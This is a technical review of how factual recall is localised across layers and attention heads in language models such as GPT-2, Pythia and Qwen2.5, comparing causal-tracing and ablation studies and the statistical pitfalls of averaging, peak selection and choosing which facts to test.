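Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B both have 28 layers, but the 7B model is wider, with 3,584 numbers per token instead of 1,536. Choe and colleagues found attention effects concentrated in early layers in both. In the wider model, the marked layer moved from 4 to 5 for attention, stayed at 4 for MLPs, and moved from 4 to 7 for the whole state. So more than doubling the width did not remove the concentration or move the marked layer for attention far. Telling whether the concentration became stronger or weaker would require the Gini values, which Choe and colleagues do not print. Someone could calculate these, along with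 the effective number of layers, from the released code and data.

Even this pair does not isolate the effect of width. Noise at three standard deviations may hide less of the subject in the wider model, and the 7B model may assign higher probabilities to its answers. If each model was tested only on facts it completed correctly, the two sets of facts could also differ.

Depth does not explain the difference between families either. GPT-J and LLaMA-3.2-3B also have 28 layers, and Choe and colleagues place both among the models with a relatively even spread. GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-14B both have 48 layers, but only the Qwen model has concentrated attention effects. In this study, model family predicts concentration better than depth or size. Comparing small GPT models with large Qwen models would make attention effects appear to become more concentrated with scale, but the models would also differ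 in family.

Choe and colleagues looked for a feature of Qwen that would explain the difference. MLP size does not explain it, since LLaMA-3.1-8B has larger MLPs than Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-14B, and recall centred on MLPs occurs with both smaller and larger MLPs. Vocabulary size, the number of heads and the use of grouped-query attention, in which heads share some of their computation, did not separate the families either. Choe and colleagues suspect that several design choices interact with training.

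They also tested whether attention mattered in Qwen only because it had to combine the tokens of long names. On 100 prompts with single-token subjects, Qwen2.5-1.5B and the 1.5B DeepSeek model built on Qwen still showed stronger early attention effects than the GPT models, which counts against that explanation, at least for those two models. GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and LLaMA-3.2-3B, which have 12, 24 and 28 layers, showed no clear attention effects at the last subject token. This does not fit Meng and colleagues' suggestion that models with few layers use early attention to process the subject's name quickly.

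### Entropy of causal effects in models of different sizes

No published study appears to compare the effective number of layers for factual recall across model sizes. The closest is by Li and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, translation and answering questions about a passage. None of these tasks tests recall of facts learned in training.

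The study of seventeen models estimated the effect of corrupting each connection in a model with edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate many patching experiments at once. It kept the 400 connections with the largest absolute scores, added up their scores in each layer and calculated H / log L from the totals. The results ranged from 0.40 to 0.74 across models and tasks. The value for each model and task appears only in the plot captions.

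Li and colleagues describe this measure as comparable across depths. Converting it into an effective number of layers shows what the same score would mean in their shallowest and deepest models:

| H / log L | GPT-2 Small, 12 layers | Llama-2-7B, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.7 layers (22% of depth) | 4.0 layers (12%) |
| 0.74 | 6.3 layers (52% of depth) | 13.0 layers (41%) |

If both models scored 0.74, Llama-2-7B would use twice as many effective layers but a smaller share of its depth. Keeping only 400 connections also removes most of any background floor, and more of it in models with more connections. Either effect could create or hide a trend with model size.

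Their main use of entropy avoids these problems because it compares two distributions over the same layers of the same model, so the normalisation cannot bias the comparison. In each model, the causal scores were consistently more concentrated than the changes in attention after fine-tuning.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the normalised entropy of attention heads' participation in circuits fell from 0.907 to 0.621 as Pythia models grew. This entropy reflects how strongly participation depends on the frequency band of the input. Heads could therefore become more specialised by frequency band while the effects of recall stayed just as widely spread across layers.

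*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* found that its main measure of how many features have a causal effect was the same at layer 20 in a model with 2 billion parameters and one with 9 billion. Like the Pythia result, this is only weak evidence about whether recall uses more layers in larger models, because the number of active layers could change while the number of causal features at one layer stayed the same.

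### Restoring attention and severing it

All the concentration results so far come from restoring or patching components. Choe and colleagues also tested the same attention layers by severing them, a method from Meng and colleagues that restores a hidden state while freezing attention or MLP outputs at their corrupted values. If those outputs matter, freezing them lowers the indirect effect. In this test, the concentration in Qwen seemed to matter much less.

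They severed the layers where each component's effects were most concentrated. The table gives the resulting fall in the average indirect effect:

| Model | MLP severed | Attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 69.5% | 31.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.4% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 83.6% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek (built on Qwen, 1.5B) | 83.6% | −0.1% |

Severing attention had the least effect in the two models where restoring early attention had looked most important. In the DeepSeek model it had almost no effect. Severing MLPs removed most of the effect in every model, including those that Choe and colleagues describe as relying on attention.

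The same conflict had already appeared in GPT-J. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports that restoring early attention at the last subject token had strong effects, but severing attention did not shift the curve. The paper accepts the severing result and concludes that attention there is not an important mediator of recall. Choe and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from a similar pattern, arguing that severing fails to suppress attention because information can reach later layers by other routes.

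The noise in the other subject tokens may also explain the clash. A restored attention output comes from a run in which the whole subject was clean, but in the severing run only one state is clean. An attention layer that reads the other subject tokens still reads noise, so its output is already partly corrupted, and holding it at its corrupted value changes little. A small drop would then not show how much attention contributes on an ordinary prompt.

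Prompts with single-token subjects could test this, because they leave no other noisy subject tokens to read. Choe and colleagues report only restoration results for those prompts. If severing attention on them caused a large drop in Qwen, noise in neighbouring tokens would probably explain the conflicting results. A small drop would suggest either that information takes other routes or that attention plays a minor role.

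In a third experiment, Choe and colleagues set attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero, five adjacent layers at a time. They took the model's 50 most likely tokens and measured what share resembled words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Zeroing attention outputs in early layers lowered this share substantially in the smaller Qwen and DeepSeek models, and in most of the other Qwen models.

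This is evidence that early attention does play a role in Qwen, but the score measures general associations with the subject instead of the right answer. The score depends on a similarity threshold of 0.7, at which "combat" matches "fight" but "movie" does not match "cinema". The knockout covers five layers, which is 31% of the layers in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 10% of those in GPT-2 XL, so it is a larger intervention in shallow models.

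The third experiment did not always match the restoration results. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, restoring attention had no clear effect at the last subject token, but knocking out early attention caused a clear drop. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen gave inconsistent results. A Gini coefficient calculated from restoration therefore describes how unevenly the ability to repair a noisy prompt is spread across layers. The layers a model depends on when the prompt is clean may be distributed differently.

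## Single facts and averages: how rewording and pooling change measured concentration

Gini coefficients and effective numbers of layers usually describe a trace averaged over many facts. This average can spread across many layers even if each fact depends on only one or two, because different facts can depend on different layers. A larger model could therefore look less localised because each fact depends on more layers, or because the layers with the strongest effect vary more from fact to fact.

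### Three wordings of one fact

Rewording a prompt can move the peak even when the fact stays the same. To demonstrate a graphical tool for tracing and editing facts, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, traced facts about two landmarks in GPT-2 XL, using three wordings for each:

| Prompt | Answer | Peak layer |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
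| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | Seattle | 14 |

The Eiffel Tower peaks span eight layers, or 17% of the model's depth. The three prompts that begin with the landmark have later peaks than the three that mention it further on, so its position in the sentence may matter, though this is based on only six prompts. Benz and colleagues say that other facts behaved similarly, but they give no figures and say that firm conclusions would need a deeper study. They also do not report tracing the same sentence twice with fresh noise, which would show how far the peak moves when the wording stays the same.

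Larger studies of rewording look at circuits, and their results differ. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 Small for each of 1,000 prompts that required choosing a singular or plural verb. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares the overlap between circuits before and after rewording with a control, the overlap between circuits from two halves of the original data. On one task in Qwen2.5-7B, the overlap was 74.9% after rewording the instruction and 65% to 70% between the halves, so rewording changed the circuit no more than a new sample of prompts did.

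Which rewordings matter can also depend on the model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on the task with John and Mary, GPT-2's circuits depended heavily on the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's changed with smaller details of wording. The same set of wordings could therefore spread out one model's average more than another's.

### The best layer for each fact

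Meng and colleagues report how well restoration works at the best place for each fact and at the best place in the averaged trace. The probabilities below are for GPT-2 XL, where corruption had lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%.

| What they restored | Best place for each fact, then averaged | Best place in the averaged trace |
|---|---|---|
| One state | 19.5% | 15.0% |
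| Ten MLP outputs | 23.6% | 15.0% |
| Ten attention outputs | 19.4% | 16.5% |

For single states, the first column covers only the subject's last token. The best state at that token recovered 60% of the lost probability on average. The best layer of the averaged trace recovered 35%, or 47% using the main text's figure of 8.7 points.

For MLP and attention outputs, the best place could be at any token, and the last subject token is not always the important one. When GPT-2 XL names the maker of Windows Media Player, the word "Windows" triggers the decisive MLP activity. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, "Mitsubishi" is the only word in the name that matters. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive word is "Madame", which could suggest France to a model that had never learned anything about her. An average taken at the last subject token includes all these cases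 as weak or even negative effects.

### Why averaging spreads out the effect

The entropy used to calculate the effective number of layers can be split into a part that comes from single facts and a part that comes from differences between them. Let p(i, l) be layer l's share of the effect for fact i, so that each fact's shares add up to 1. Let q(l) be the average of these shares over all facts. Then

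H(q) = mean of H(p(i)) + JSD

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the facts' distributions differ:

JSD = mean over facts of Σ p(i, l) × log( p(i, l) / q(l) )

The first equation follows from splitting the logarithm into log p(i, l) − log q(l). The first term gives minus the mean entropy of the single facts. In the second term, averaging p(i, l) over facts gives q(l), which leaves −Σ q(l) × log q(l), the entropy of the average.

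The JSD is never negative, and is zero only if every fact has the same distribution. Averaging therefore cannot make the entropy lower than it is for the typical fact. Taking exponentials gives

exp(H(q)) = exp(mean H) × exp(JSD)

The first factor is a typical effective number of layers for one fact. The second ranges from 1, when all the facts have the same distribution, to the number of facts, when no two share a layer.

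Suppose each Eiffel Tower prompt had its whole effect at its peak layer. Each would have an entropy of 0 and one effective layer. Their average would have a third of the effect at each of layers 12, 16 and 20, giving it an entropy of log 3 and three effective layers, even though no single prompt has an effect at more than one layer. The Gini coefficient would fall only slightly, from 0.98 to 0.94 in a 48-layer model.

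Researchers often average the raw effects before calculating the shares. The same equation then holds if each fact is weighted by the sum of its effects, so facts with larger total effects count for more. This requires that the effects are positive or that the researcher has already dealt with the negative ones.

### Depth biases both the average and the maximum

A deeper model has more layers over which facts can differ. Suppose every fact depends on exactly one layer, and these layers are distributed evenly over the middle third of the model:

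| | 24 layers | 48 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Effective layers for each fact | 1 | 1 |
| Effective layers after averaging | 8 | 16 |
| Effective layers after averaging, as a share of depth | 33% | 33% |

The averaged trace makes the deeper model look half as localised when we count layers, although each fact still uses only one. A researcher who wanted to monitor every layer that matters for at least one fact would need the figure of 16, but that figure doesn't show that single facts have become more spread out.

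Taking the maximum for each fact avoids this problem but introduces the opposite bias, because the highest point on a noisy curve is partly high by chance. Suppose no layer has any effect, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest error would average about 8 points across 12 layers, 10 across 24 and 11 across 48, so the deepest model would appear to have the strongest peaks.

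This bias is smaller when errors in neighbouring layers are related, as they usually are, and when a real peak stands well above the rest. Still, some of the gap between 19.5% and 15.0% in GPT-2 XL may come from choosing the highest of 48 noisy results.

One remedy is to choose each fact's best layer using half of the noise draws and measure its effect with the other half. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) instead chooses a layer from a separate measurement that involves no patching, then patches an earlier layer and reads the effect only at the chosen layer and its neighbours. The paper calls reporting only the peak "opportunistic". Two related grammatical contrasts peaked at different layers in all 13 of its models.

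Entropy calculated for single facts errs in the opposite direction, because random error creates a higher spurious floor in one fact's trace than in an average over many facts. Averaging several noise draws for each fact before calculating entropy lowers this floor.

### Birds, organs and car parts at three model sizes

The choice of subject matter can change how the peak appears to move with size. Burger, Hu and Le (2024), in *Beyond Individual Facts*, traced facts in 34 categories through GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL. The categories cover birds, dogs, human organ systems and car systems. Burger and colleagues generated about 120,000 facts with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and traced those that each model completed correctly. They also traced Meng and colleagues' facts as a baseline. These are some of the peak layers for MLP outputs at the last subject token:

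| Facts about | Medium, 24 layers | Large, 36 layers | XL, 48 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assorted people, places and companies (baseline) | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| Crows and ravens | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| The rest of the crow family | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| The respiratory system | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| Car engines | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The choice of facts can reverse the trend measured across the same models. With the baseline facts, the peak moves from 21% of the way up GPT-2 Medium to 35% of the way up GPT-2 XL. With facts about engines, it moves from 21% to 10%.

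The categories also allow a rough test of whether peak layers vary more in deeper models. If each category had its whole effect at its peak layer, averaging the categories would give about 2.7 effective layers in GPT-2 Medium (11% of its depth), 1.7 in Large (5%) and 5.2 in XL (11%). So the peaks vary over the most layers in XL, the deepest model, but over about the same fraction of depth as in Medium, the shallowest.

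The whole curves show the same pattern. Burger and colleagues calculated how similar the layer rankings were for each pair of categories. From GPT-2 Medium to XL, the average correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.82 among the bird categories and from 0.88 to 0.76 among the dog categories. The correlation between bird facts and the baseline fell from 0.39 to 0.11. The figures for GPT-2 Large are harder to use because three of its four correlations within groups are identical to the correlations with the baseline, which looks like a copying error.

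None of this is strong evidence about particular layers. Burger and colleagues describe the confidence intervals around their curves as extremely wide and see no clear order in the peak layers. The frequent peaks at layer 5 may also come partly from the restoration window. If Burger and colleagues kept Meng and colleagues' ten-layer window, windows near the bottom of the model contain fewer than ten layers. When the lowest layers matter, the peak will then tend to fall at one of the first full windows, around layer 4 or 5, whatever the model's depth.

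The generated sentences differ from the baseline in form as well as topic. They are statements of up to about 15 words, and the answer is often just the last word. In one example, both the subject and the answer are "bronchi", so the model could copy the answer from the prompt. The low correlation with the baseline may therefore reflect sentence style more than the kind of knowledge.

### Recall, shortcuts and guesses in one average

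Facts can also differ in how the model arrives at the answer. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, sorted prompts for GPT-2 XL into several groups, three of which involve completing facts:

- For exact recall, the model gives the right answer consistently across rewordings, the subject is well known, and the researchers' filters find no obvious clue in the prompt.
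- For heuristics, the subject is an invented name, so the model cannot have learned the fact and must rely on something like the name's apparent nationality.
- For guesswork, the answer is of the right type, such as a city, but changes when the question is reworded.

They traced 1,000 prompts from each group and divided the results by the total effect. Only exact recall showed the clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token. When they mixed the three groups in nearly equal parts, the average showed much the same peak, even though two thirds of the prompts came from groups that did not show it on their own. Results for Llama 2 7B and 13B supported the same conclusions.

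Saynova and colleagues also checked the 1,209 facts that Meng and colleagues collected. They judged 510 likely to rely on heuristics and 365 unlikely to have been memorised, because their subjects were obscure. If a larger model recalls more of such facts exactly than a smaller one does, its averaged peak could be taller even if both models recall the facts they share in the same way.

Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their filters let some shortcuts through, and that the results within a group still depend on the answer's probability. Even so, tracing each group separately is more informative than tracing the mixture. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) similarly proposes grouping prompts that the model seems to process alike before looking for a circuit in each group. A single circuit for mixed prompts can reproduce the model's behaviour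 about as well as separate ones, so one cannot tell from a good score whether the circuit combines several mechanisms.

### Error bars for a difference between models

A comparison needs more facts when the measured effects vary more from fact to fact. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effects of single connections in GPT-2 Small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. If layer effects varied as much across facts, the standard error of the average effect would be 29% of the mean with three facts, 5% with 100 and 1.6% with 1,000.

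Méloux and colleagues also drew 100 new samples from each dataset, with replacement, and used each sample to search for a circuit. On average, two of these circuits shared 56% of their combined connections. The circuits were less stable in Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 Small, so an error bar from a small model may be too narrow for a larger one. These circuits come from fast approximations on simple tasks, and the two models differ in family as well as size.

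The same resampling can give a confidence interval for the difference between two models:

1. Trace the same facts in both models, with the same wordings and several noise draws, and save every curve. These have to be shared facts, which both models answer correctly.
2. Draw facts at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original. Each time a fact comes up, include all its wordings, and use the same sample for both models.
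3. Recalculate the measure for each model, giving every fact equal weight however many wordings it has. Repeat any choice of peak layer as well. Record the difference between the models.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

Keeping a fact's wordings together matters because they are not independent evidence. Saynova and colleagues' 1,322 exact-recall prompts for GPT-2 XL come from only 191 facts, or about seven prompts per fact. If all the wordings of a fact gave the same trace, treating the prompts as independent would make the error bars too narrow by a factor of 2.6. Facts that share a relation, such as place of birth, may also give similar traces. Saynova and colleagues' fact prompts cover seven relations, so they support only cautious claims about facts in general.

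For a fixed number of traces, new facts usually help more than new wordings. If b² is the variance between facts, w² the variance between wordings of one fact, F the number of facts and m the number of wordings for each, then

variance of the average = b² / F + w² / (F × m)

If b² and w² both equal 1, the standard error is 0.105 for 100 facts traced in ten wordings each, and 0.045 for 1,000 facts traced in one wording each. But estimating w² requires at least two wordings for some of the facts.

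Using the same facts in both models can narrow the interval considerably, because a fact with an unusual trace in one model may have an unusual trace in the other. For models A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

Suppose the estimated effective number of layers has a standard error of 0.5 for each of two models. The difference between the estimates has a standard error of 0.71 if they are independent, but 0.32 if their correlation is 0.8.

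Researchers can run the procedure separately for the mean entropy of single facts and for the JSD. If only the JSD is higher in the larger model, its facts differ more from one another but are no more spread out on average. Resampling facts does not remove the biases from noisy maxima or noisy entropies, because every new sample contains them too. Researchers still need more noise draws per fact, or separate draws for choosing and measuring the peak.

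## Counting attention heads in Pythia and Qwen2.5: how the choice of facts reverses a trend

Tracing only shared facts keeps the comparison fair, but it leaves out every fact the weakest model can't recall. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested three sizes of Pythia on the facts each model could recall, and separately on the facts all three could recall. From the middle model to the largest, the number of attention heads whose removal destroyed recall fell from 36 to 4 on per-model facts but rose from 50 to 93 on shared facts.

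### Three Pythia models and 493 facts

Venkatesh put together 493 short prompts with single-token answers, covering ten areas that include geography, sport and mythology. The per-model facts for each model were those whose answer was among the model's top three predictions.

The experiment starts from an undamaged prompt and zeroes attention heads in greedy order, most damaging first, until the model has lost 80% of its accuracy. The damage count is the number of heads zeroed, so a low count means recall depends on few heads.

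| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads in the model | 144 | 384 | 1,024 |
| Per-model facts | 91 | 265 | 357 |
| Damage count, per-model facts | 135 | 36 | 4 |
| As a share of all heads | 94% | 9.4% | 0.4% |
| Damage count, 84 shared facts | 135 | 50 | 93 |
| As a share of all heads | 94% | 13% | 9% |

In every row, recall in Pythia-160M depends on more heads, and a larger share of heads, than recall in either bigger model. Someone who compared only the smallest and largest models would therefore conclude that recall becomes more concentrated with scale.

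The change from 1.4B to 6.9B is less clear. On per-model facts, the count falls to a ninth and the share to a twenty-fourth. On shared facts, the count nearly doubles while the share falls by about a third. So the larger model depends on a smaller fraction of its heads for both sets of facts, but it depends on fewer heads only for per-model facts.

These counts are upper bounds, because a greedy search doesn't always find the smallest set. It tests one head at a time, so it can overlook a head that has a backup. Accuracy is also coarse. With 84 facts, each lost answer lowers it by 1.2 percentage points, so many of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-6.9B probably tie.

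The result for Pythia-160M is odd. Before the 135th removal, the model had only ten heads left but still kept more than a fifth of its accuracy, even though ten heads can carry very little information about the subject to the end of the prompt. Some answers may be easy to guess, as with "Basketball was invented by", where the expected answer is just "James".

The Pythia-6.9B results have a more serious problem. Venkatesh writes that removing all the heads in layer 16 caused 100% damage on per-model facts, but that no single layer caused more than 30% damage on shared facts. The shared facts are a subset of the per-model facts, so a model that loses all 357 answers must also lose these 84. The two statements cannot both be true if they describe accuracy on the full sets.

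The "shared" and "per-model" labels may have been swapped somewhere. An appendix places the most important head for shared facts in layer 16 and the most important head for per-model facts in layer 4. If layer 16 destroyed only the 84 shared facts, the loss on all 357 would be 24%, under the 30% limit. Swapping the damage counts too would give 93 on per-model facts and 4 on shared facts, which would reverse both trends. Nothing in the paper confirms a swap, but the numbers are safer to use as an illustration of how much the choice of facts can matter than as a measurement of Pythia-6.9B.

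### Why larger models have different facts

The per-model set for Pythia-160M is almost the same as the shared set, since 84 of its 91 facts are shared. For Pythia-6.9B, only 24% of the per-model facts are shared, so its damage count of 4 was measured mostly on facts that at least one of the smaller models did not know.

These extra facts are likely to be rarer ones. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked language models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and used software to check whether the references were real. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

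recall quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve, P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in training data.

For a topic with 10,000 works, the formula gives a quality of 0.11 at 7 billion parameters and 0.35 at 70 billion. A model ten times as large could recall a topic just as well even if it were more than a thousand times rarer. Model size accounted for 42.1% of the variation in quality, and topic frequency for a further 17.8%.

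The references show the same shift. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B model. Smith and colleagues' study is correlational, covers only scholarly references, and leaves 40% of the variation unexplained. Still, it gives good reason to expect that a larger model's correct answers include more obscure facts.

Both sets of facts have a selection problem. When each model is tested on the facts it knows, the damage count can fall because a larger model uses fewer heads for the same fact, or because the additional facts it knows are easier to destroy. Using only facts that all the models know rules out the second explanation, but limits the test to what the weakest model knows. In Pythia, these shared facts are 17% of the 493, and probably the most familiar ones, so the result may not apply to the other 83%.

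### Matching by frequency or confidence

Shared facts may also be harder to destroy simply because the larger models know them well. Venkatesh reports an average logit gap, a measure of how strongly the model favours the right answer, for both sets:

| Model and facts | Average logit gap | Fall after removing the top head | Fall as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, per-model | 1.006 | 0.903 | 90% |
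| Pythia-1.4B, shared | 1.202 | 0.552 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B, per-model | 0.647 | 0.655 | 101% |
| Pythia-6.9B, shared | 1.098 | 0.827 | 75% |

In Pythia-6.9B, the gap is 70% larger on shared facts. Suppose each head adds 0.02 to the gap, and the model loses a fact when the gap reaches zero. A fact with a gap of 0.65 would need 33 head removals and one with a gap of 1.10 would need 55, although the model spreads both facts equally widely. A difference in confidence can therefore raise the damage count without any difference in localisation, but the 70% increase in this simple example is far smaller than the jump from 4 to 93.

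The last column suggests that the trend may also depend on the score. The paper doesn't give the unit for the fall, but it is probably logits, because a fall of 0.827 in accuracy would pass the 80% threshold with one head instead of 93. If so, Pythia-6.9B depends more on its top head than Pythia-1.4B does for both sets of facts, and the trend no longer reverses. The average gap can be misleading, though, because a large fall on a few facts can cancel small gaps on many others.

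Matching facts by frequency is one way to separate these explanations. The Pythia models were trained on the same public text, so a researcher can count how often each subject and answer appear together in it, sort the facts into frequency bands and compare the models within each band. Qwen's training data is not public, so a comparison that includes it would need a substitute for these counts, such as the count of scholarly works that Smith and colleagues used.

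Matching facts by frequency keeps obscure facts in the comparison, but a larger model will usually be more confident about a fact of the same frequency. The alternative is to match by confidence, as Park and Jo did for diffusion models, pairing facts with similar clean probabilities or logit gaps, but the larger model's facts will then tend to be rarer. If the damage count rises with model size under both kinds of matching, neither rarity nor confidence is likely to be the whole explanation.

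Comparing two models at a time would also help, because Pythia-160M restricts the shared set to 84 facts. Pythia-1.4B recalls 265 of the 493 facts and Pythia-6.9B recalls 357, so those two must have at least 129 in common. A separate damage count for the facts that only the larger model recalls would show directly whether those facts lower its total.

Another check is to test how many of the shared facts survive removing the four heads behind Pythia-6.9B's low count. Removing those heads must have destroyed at least 286 of the model's 357 facts. Only 273 of the 357 are outside the shared set, so at least 13 shared facts must have been destroyed too. If the removal destroyed 80% of the shared facts, the count of 93 would come from a poor greedy search. If most of the shared facts survived, the two sets would depend on different heads.

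### Removing one head in Pythia and one in Qwen2.5

Venkatesh ran the same test on three Qwen2.5 models. The results table gives a damage count of 1 for all three, on both per-model and shared facts. Each removal in Qwen2.5 takes out much more of the model than one in Pythia, so the lower count doesn't necessarily mean that facts are more localised than in Pythia, where the count was 50 or 93.

An attention head works with three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. To decide how much attention the current token pays to an earlier one, the head compares the current token's query with the earlier token's key. It then adds up the earlier tokens' values, weighted by attention:

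head output = Σ attention(t) × value(t)

In standard multi-head attention, which Pythia uses, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, which Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) introduced in *GQA* to speed up text generation. Each group of query heads shares one key head and one value head, so the model stores and loads fewer keys and values.

Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads in each layer but only two key-value heads, so each key-value head serves six query heads. Setting one key-value head's values to zero makes all six outputs zero, because each output is a weighted sum of those values.

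| Model | Units one can remove | One unit as a share of its layer's heads | One unit as a share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 6% | 0.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48 | 50% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 | 50% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 112 | 25% | 0.9% |

One removal in Qwen2.5-7B therefore affects about nine times as large a share of the model's heads as one removal in Pythia-6.9B. Venkatesh's results for the task with John and Mary show the grouping: the five most important heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, which all share one key-value head.

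Counting query heads in both families changes some of the comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B loses 80% of its recall when seven query heads (0.9% of the total) are removed. On shared facts, the same loss in Pythia-6.9B requires removing 93 heads (9%). On per-model facts, it requires removing only four (0.4%), so Pythia looks more localised. The result is steadier for the smaller pair, where the number is six query heads for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 36 or 50 for Pythia-1.4B, depending on the set of facts.

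For another of Venkatesh's tasks, continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens, converting removals to query heads can reverse the comparison between the model families. The two larger Pythia models needed 22 and 28 removals, and the two larger Qwen models needed six each. If those six removals each took out a different key-value head, they disabled 36 and 42 query heads, or 11% and 5% of all heads in the Qwen models, compared with 6% and 3% in Pythia.

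Researchers who shrink models also have to choose between these units. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) removes a key-value head together with all its query heads. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025) instead zeroes the output of a single query head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and other models. Zeroing one query head is closer to removing one Pythia head.

Running Venkatesh's test with single query heads would show whether one head in the group accounts for most of the effect or all six or seven contribute. An experimenter could also remove Pythia-1.4B's heads in blocks of eight, so that each removal takes out half a layer's attention, as in Qwen2.5-1.5B. If this brought Pythia's damage count down close to 1, the difference between the families would come mainly from the size of the unit removed.

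### Whether layer 0 in Qwen2.5 holds facts

In the two larger Qwen models, the damaging key-value head is in layer 0, the first layer. Removing attention there cut the number of correct facts by 97.2% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 92.8% in Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 36.4% in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

It is unclear which heads Venkatesh removed. The caption of the table with these figures describes removing every attention head in layer 0, while the main text gives the same percentages for removing only the top key-value head. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing one key-value head would remove half of the layer's attention.

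The reported accuracies match shares of the full set of 493 facts, so Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 299 correct answers to about 8. It is unclear whether the model lost its facts or lost the ability to process text at all.

Two studies give good reason to suspect general damage. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted one layer at a time from GPT-2 and Pythia models and measured their predictions on ordinary text. Deleting a middle layer did little harm, but deleting the first was catastrophic. They suggest that the first layer works as an extension of the embedding, so that without it the later layers receive unfamiliar input. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also found that only deleting the first layer badly hurt general prediction.

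Those experiments deleted the MLP along with the attention heads. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) zeroed single heads in a small four-layer transformer and found that, late in training, every head in layer 0 was critical. It cautions that zeroing a head gives later layers inputs unlike any from training, and suggests replacing the head's output with an average instead.

In Venkatesh's results for both larger Qwen models, the key-value head that matters most for facts also matters most for the task with John and Mary, which requires no stored facts. Choe and colleagues used restoration to trace the same two models and found attention effects most concentrated at different layers, 4 and 5. A head that prepares the input for every task would explain both observations.

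Some evidence suggests otherwise. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing heads from any other layer improved factual accuracy, so zeroing heads doesn't by itself cause the damage. On the task with John and Mary, removing a random head from a middle layer also did no harm. Removing the top head made Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B favour the wrong name. A model that could no longer process the prompt would more likely favour neither name, though it might repeat the one that appeared most often.

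None of these controls removes a different part of layer 0. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) shows that the choice of control can decide the result. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a group of 443 heads destroyed 97.1% of the model's ability on repeated sequences. Removing 443 other heads destroyed only 2.9%, but removing a random set with the same number of heads in each layer as the original group destroyed 90.5%. About half of the heads in the random set belonged to the original group, so the comparison was not clean. Even so, a control from other layers cannot rule out that almost any large removal from layer 0 would do the same damage.

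In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the obvious control is to remove the other key-value head in layer 0. Venkatesh also does not report how removing the top head affects predictions on ordinary text or simple tasks such as copying a word. If the model kept those abilities but lost the facts, the case for a factual bottleneck would be much stronger.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran this kind of test on five models and six tasks, including arithmetic, logic and school science questions. For each task, they found the attention heads and MLPs that mattered most and zeroed them. For most tasks, this lowered accuracy more than zeroing the same numbers of randomly chosen heads and MLPs.

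But zeroing the components chosen for a different task did nearly as much damage. With one method of choosing components, zeroing a task's own set lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing the other tasks' sets did on average. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. Zeroing a set of components can therefore do more damage than zeroing a random set, even if the components aren't specific to the task. Without a comparison to other tasks' components, the layer-0 result shows that Qwen2.5 needs this attention to answer factual prompts, but not that its facts are localised there.

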